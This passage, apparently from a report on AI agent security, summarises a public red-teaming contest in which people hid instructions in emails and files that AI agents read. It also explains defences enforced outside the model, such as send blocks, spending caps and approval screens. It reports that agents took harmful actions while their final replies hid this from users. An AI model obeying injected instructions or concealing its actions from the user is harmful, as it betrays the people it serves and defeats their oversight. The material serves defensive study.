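In a public contest in late 2025, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 current models by hiding instructions in material the models had to read (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The contest used 41 scenarios, such as sorting email or fixing software. An attack generally counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes.

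Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest r(x) in a set can't be smaller than the average, so each rate is an approximate lower limit on that model's worst-case failure probability over the prompts participants tried. A claim that r(x) was at most 0.1% for all of those prompts would have been false for every model. The rates may be too low, because participants asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts and the rest counted as failed attacks.

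Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. However, participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning.

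Attacks often carried over from one model to another. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. According to CAISI, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. These results are direct evidence against treating different models as independent safeguards. The contest has held new rounds through August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so developers can test newer models against attacks that people write for those models.

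### Limits enforced outside the model

Other guarantees hold whether or not the model refuses. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's incoming email, and the mail server rejects every request from the assistant to send a message. An attacker may find a prompt that makes the model try to forward private mail with probability 1. As long as the server enforces the rule, the chance that the assistant sends anything is still zero, for every prompt and at every temperature. The set S now contains all prompts, so the attacker can't choose one outside it.

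Glukhov and colleagues recommend this approach, which they borrow from computer security. Nobody can prove in general that a program is harmless, so engineers restrict what it can access. The researchers also favour rules about an output's form over rules about its meaning, because a program can check form reliably. A fixed list of approved replies is an extreme example of a rule about form.

Some limits restrict the damage instead of the probability. If payment software limits an agent to spending $50 a day, attacks that succeed every day would cost at most $1,500 over 30 days. An operator can calculate this worst possible loss without knowing r(x), as long as the software that enforces the limit has no exploitable bugs.

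Human approval is a weaker limit because people make mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause them. The contest scored attacks partly on how well the model's final reply hid what it had done, so a person who relied on that reply would often have approved a harmful action. The approval screen should show the recipient and amount directly from the payment software, not from the model's reply.

Permissions also interact. An assistant can leak private files if it can both read them and connect to the outside, but not if it can do only one of these. An operator who checks each permission separately could miss this risk, just as a filter can miss harm that arises only when harmless parts are combined.

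These limits take away useful abilities along with dangerous ones. An assistant that can't send email can't reply to it, and an agent with a low spending limit can't book a flight. The limits also work only when the harm requires an action that some other component can block. If a user asks a general-purpose chatbot for dangerous information, the answer itself is the harm, and the chatbot must be able to write free text to be useful. The domain certificates of Emde and colleagues come closest to covering that case, but only for a chatbot with a narrow subject and for one forbidden text at a time.
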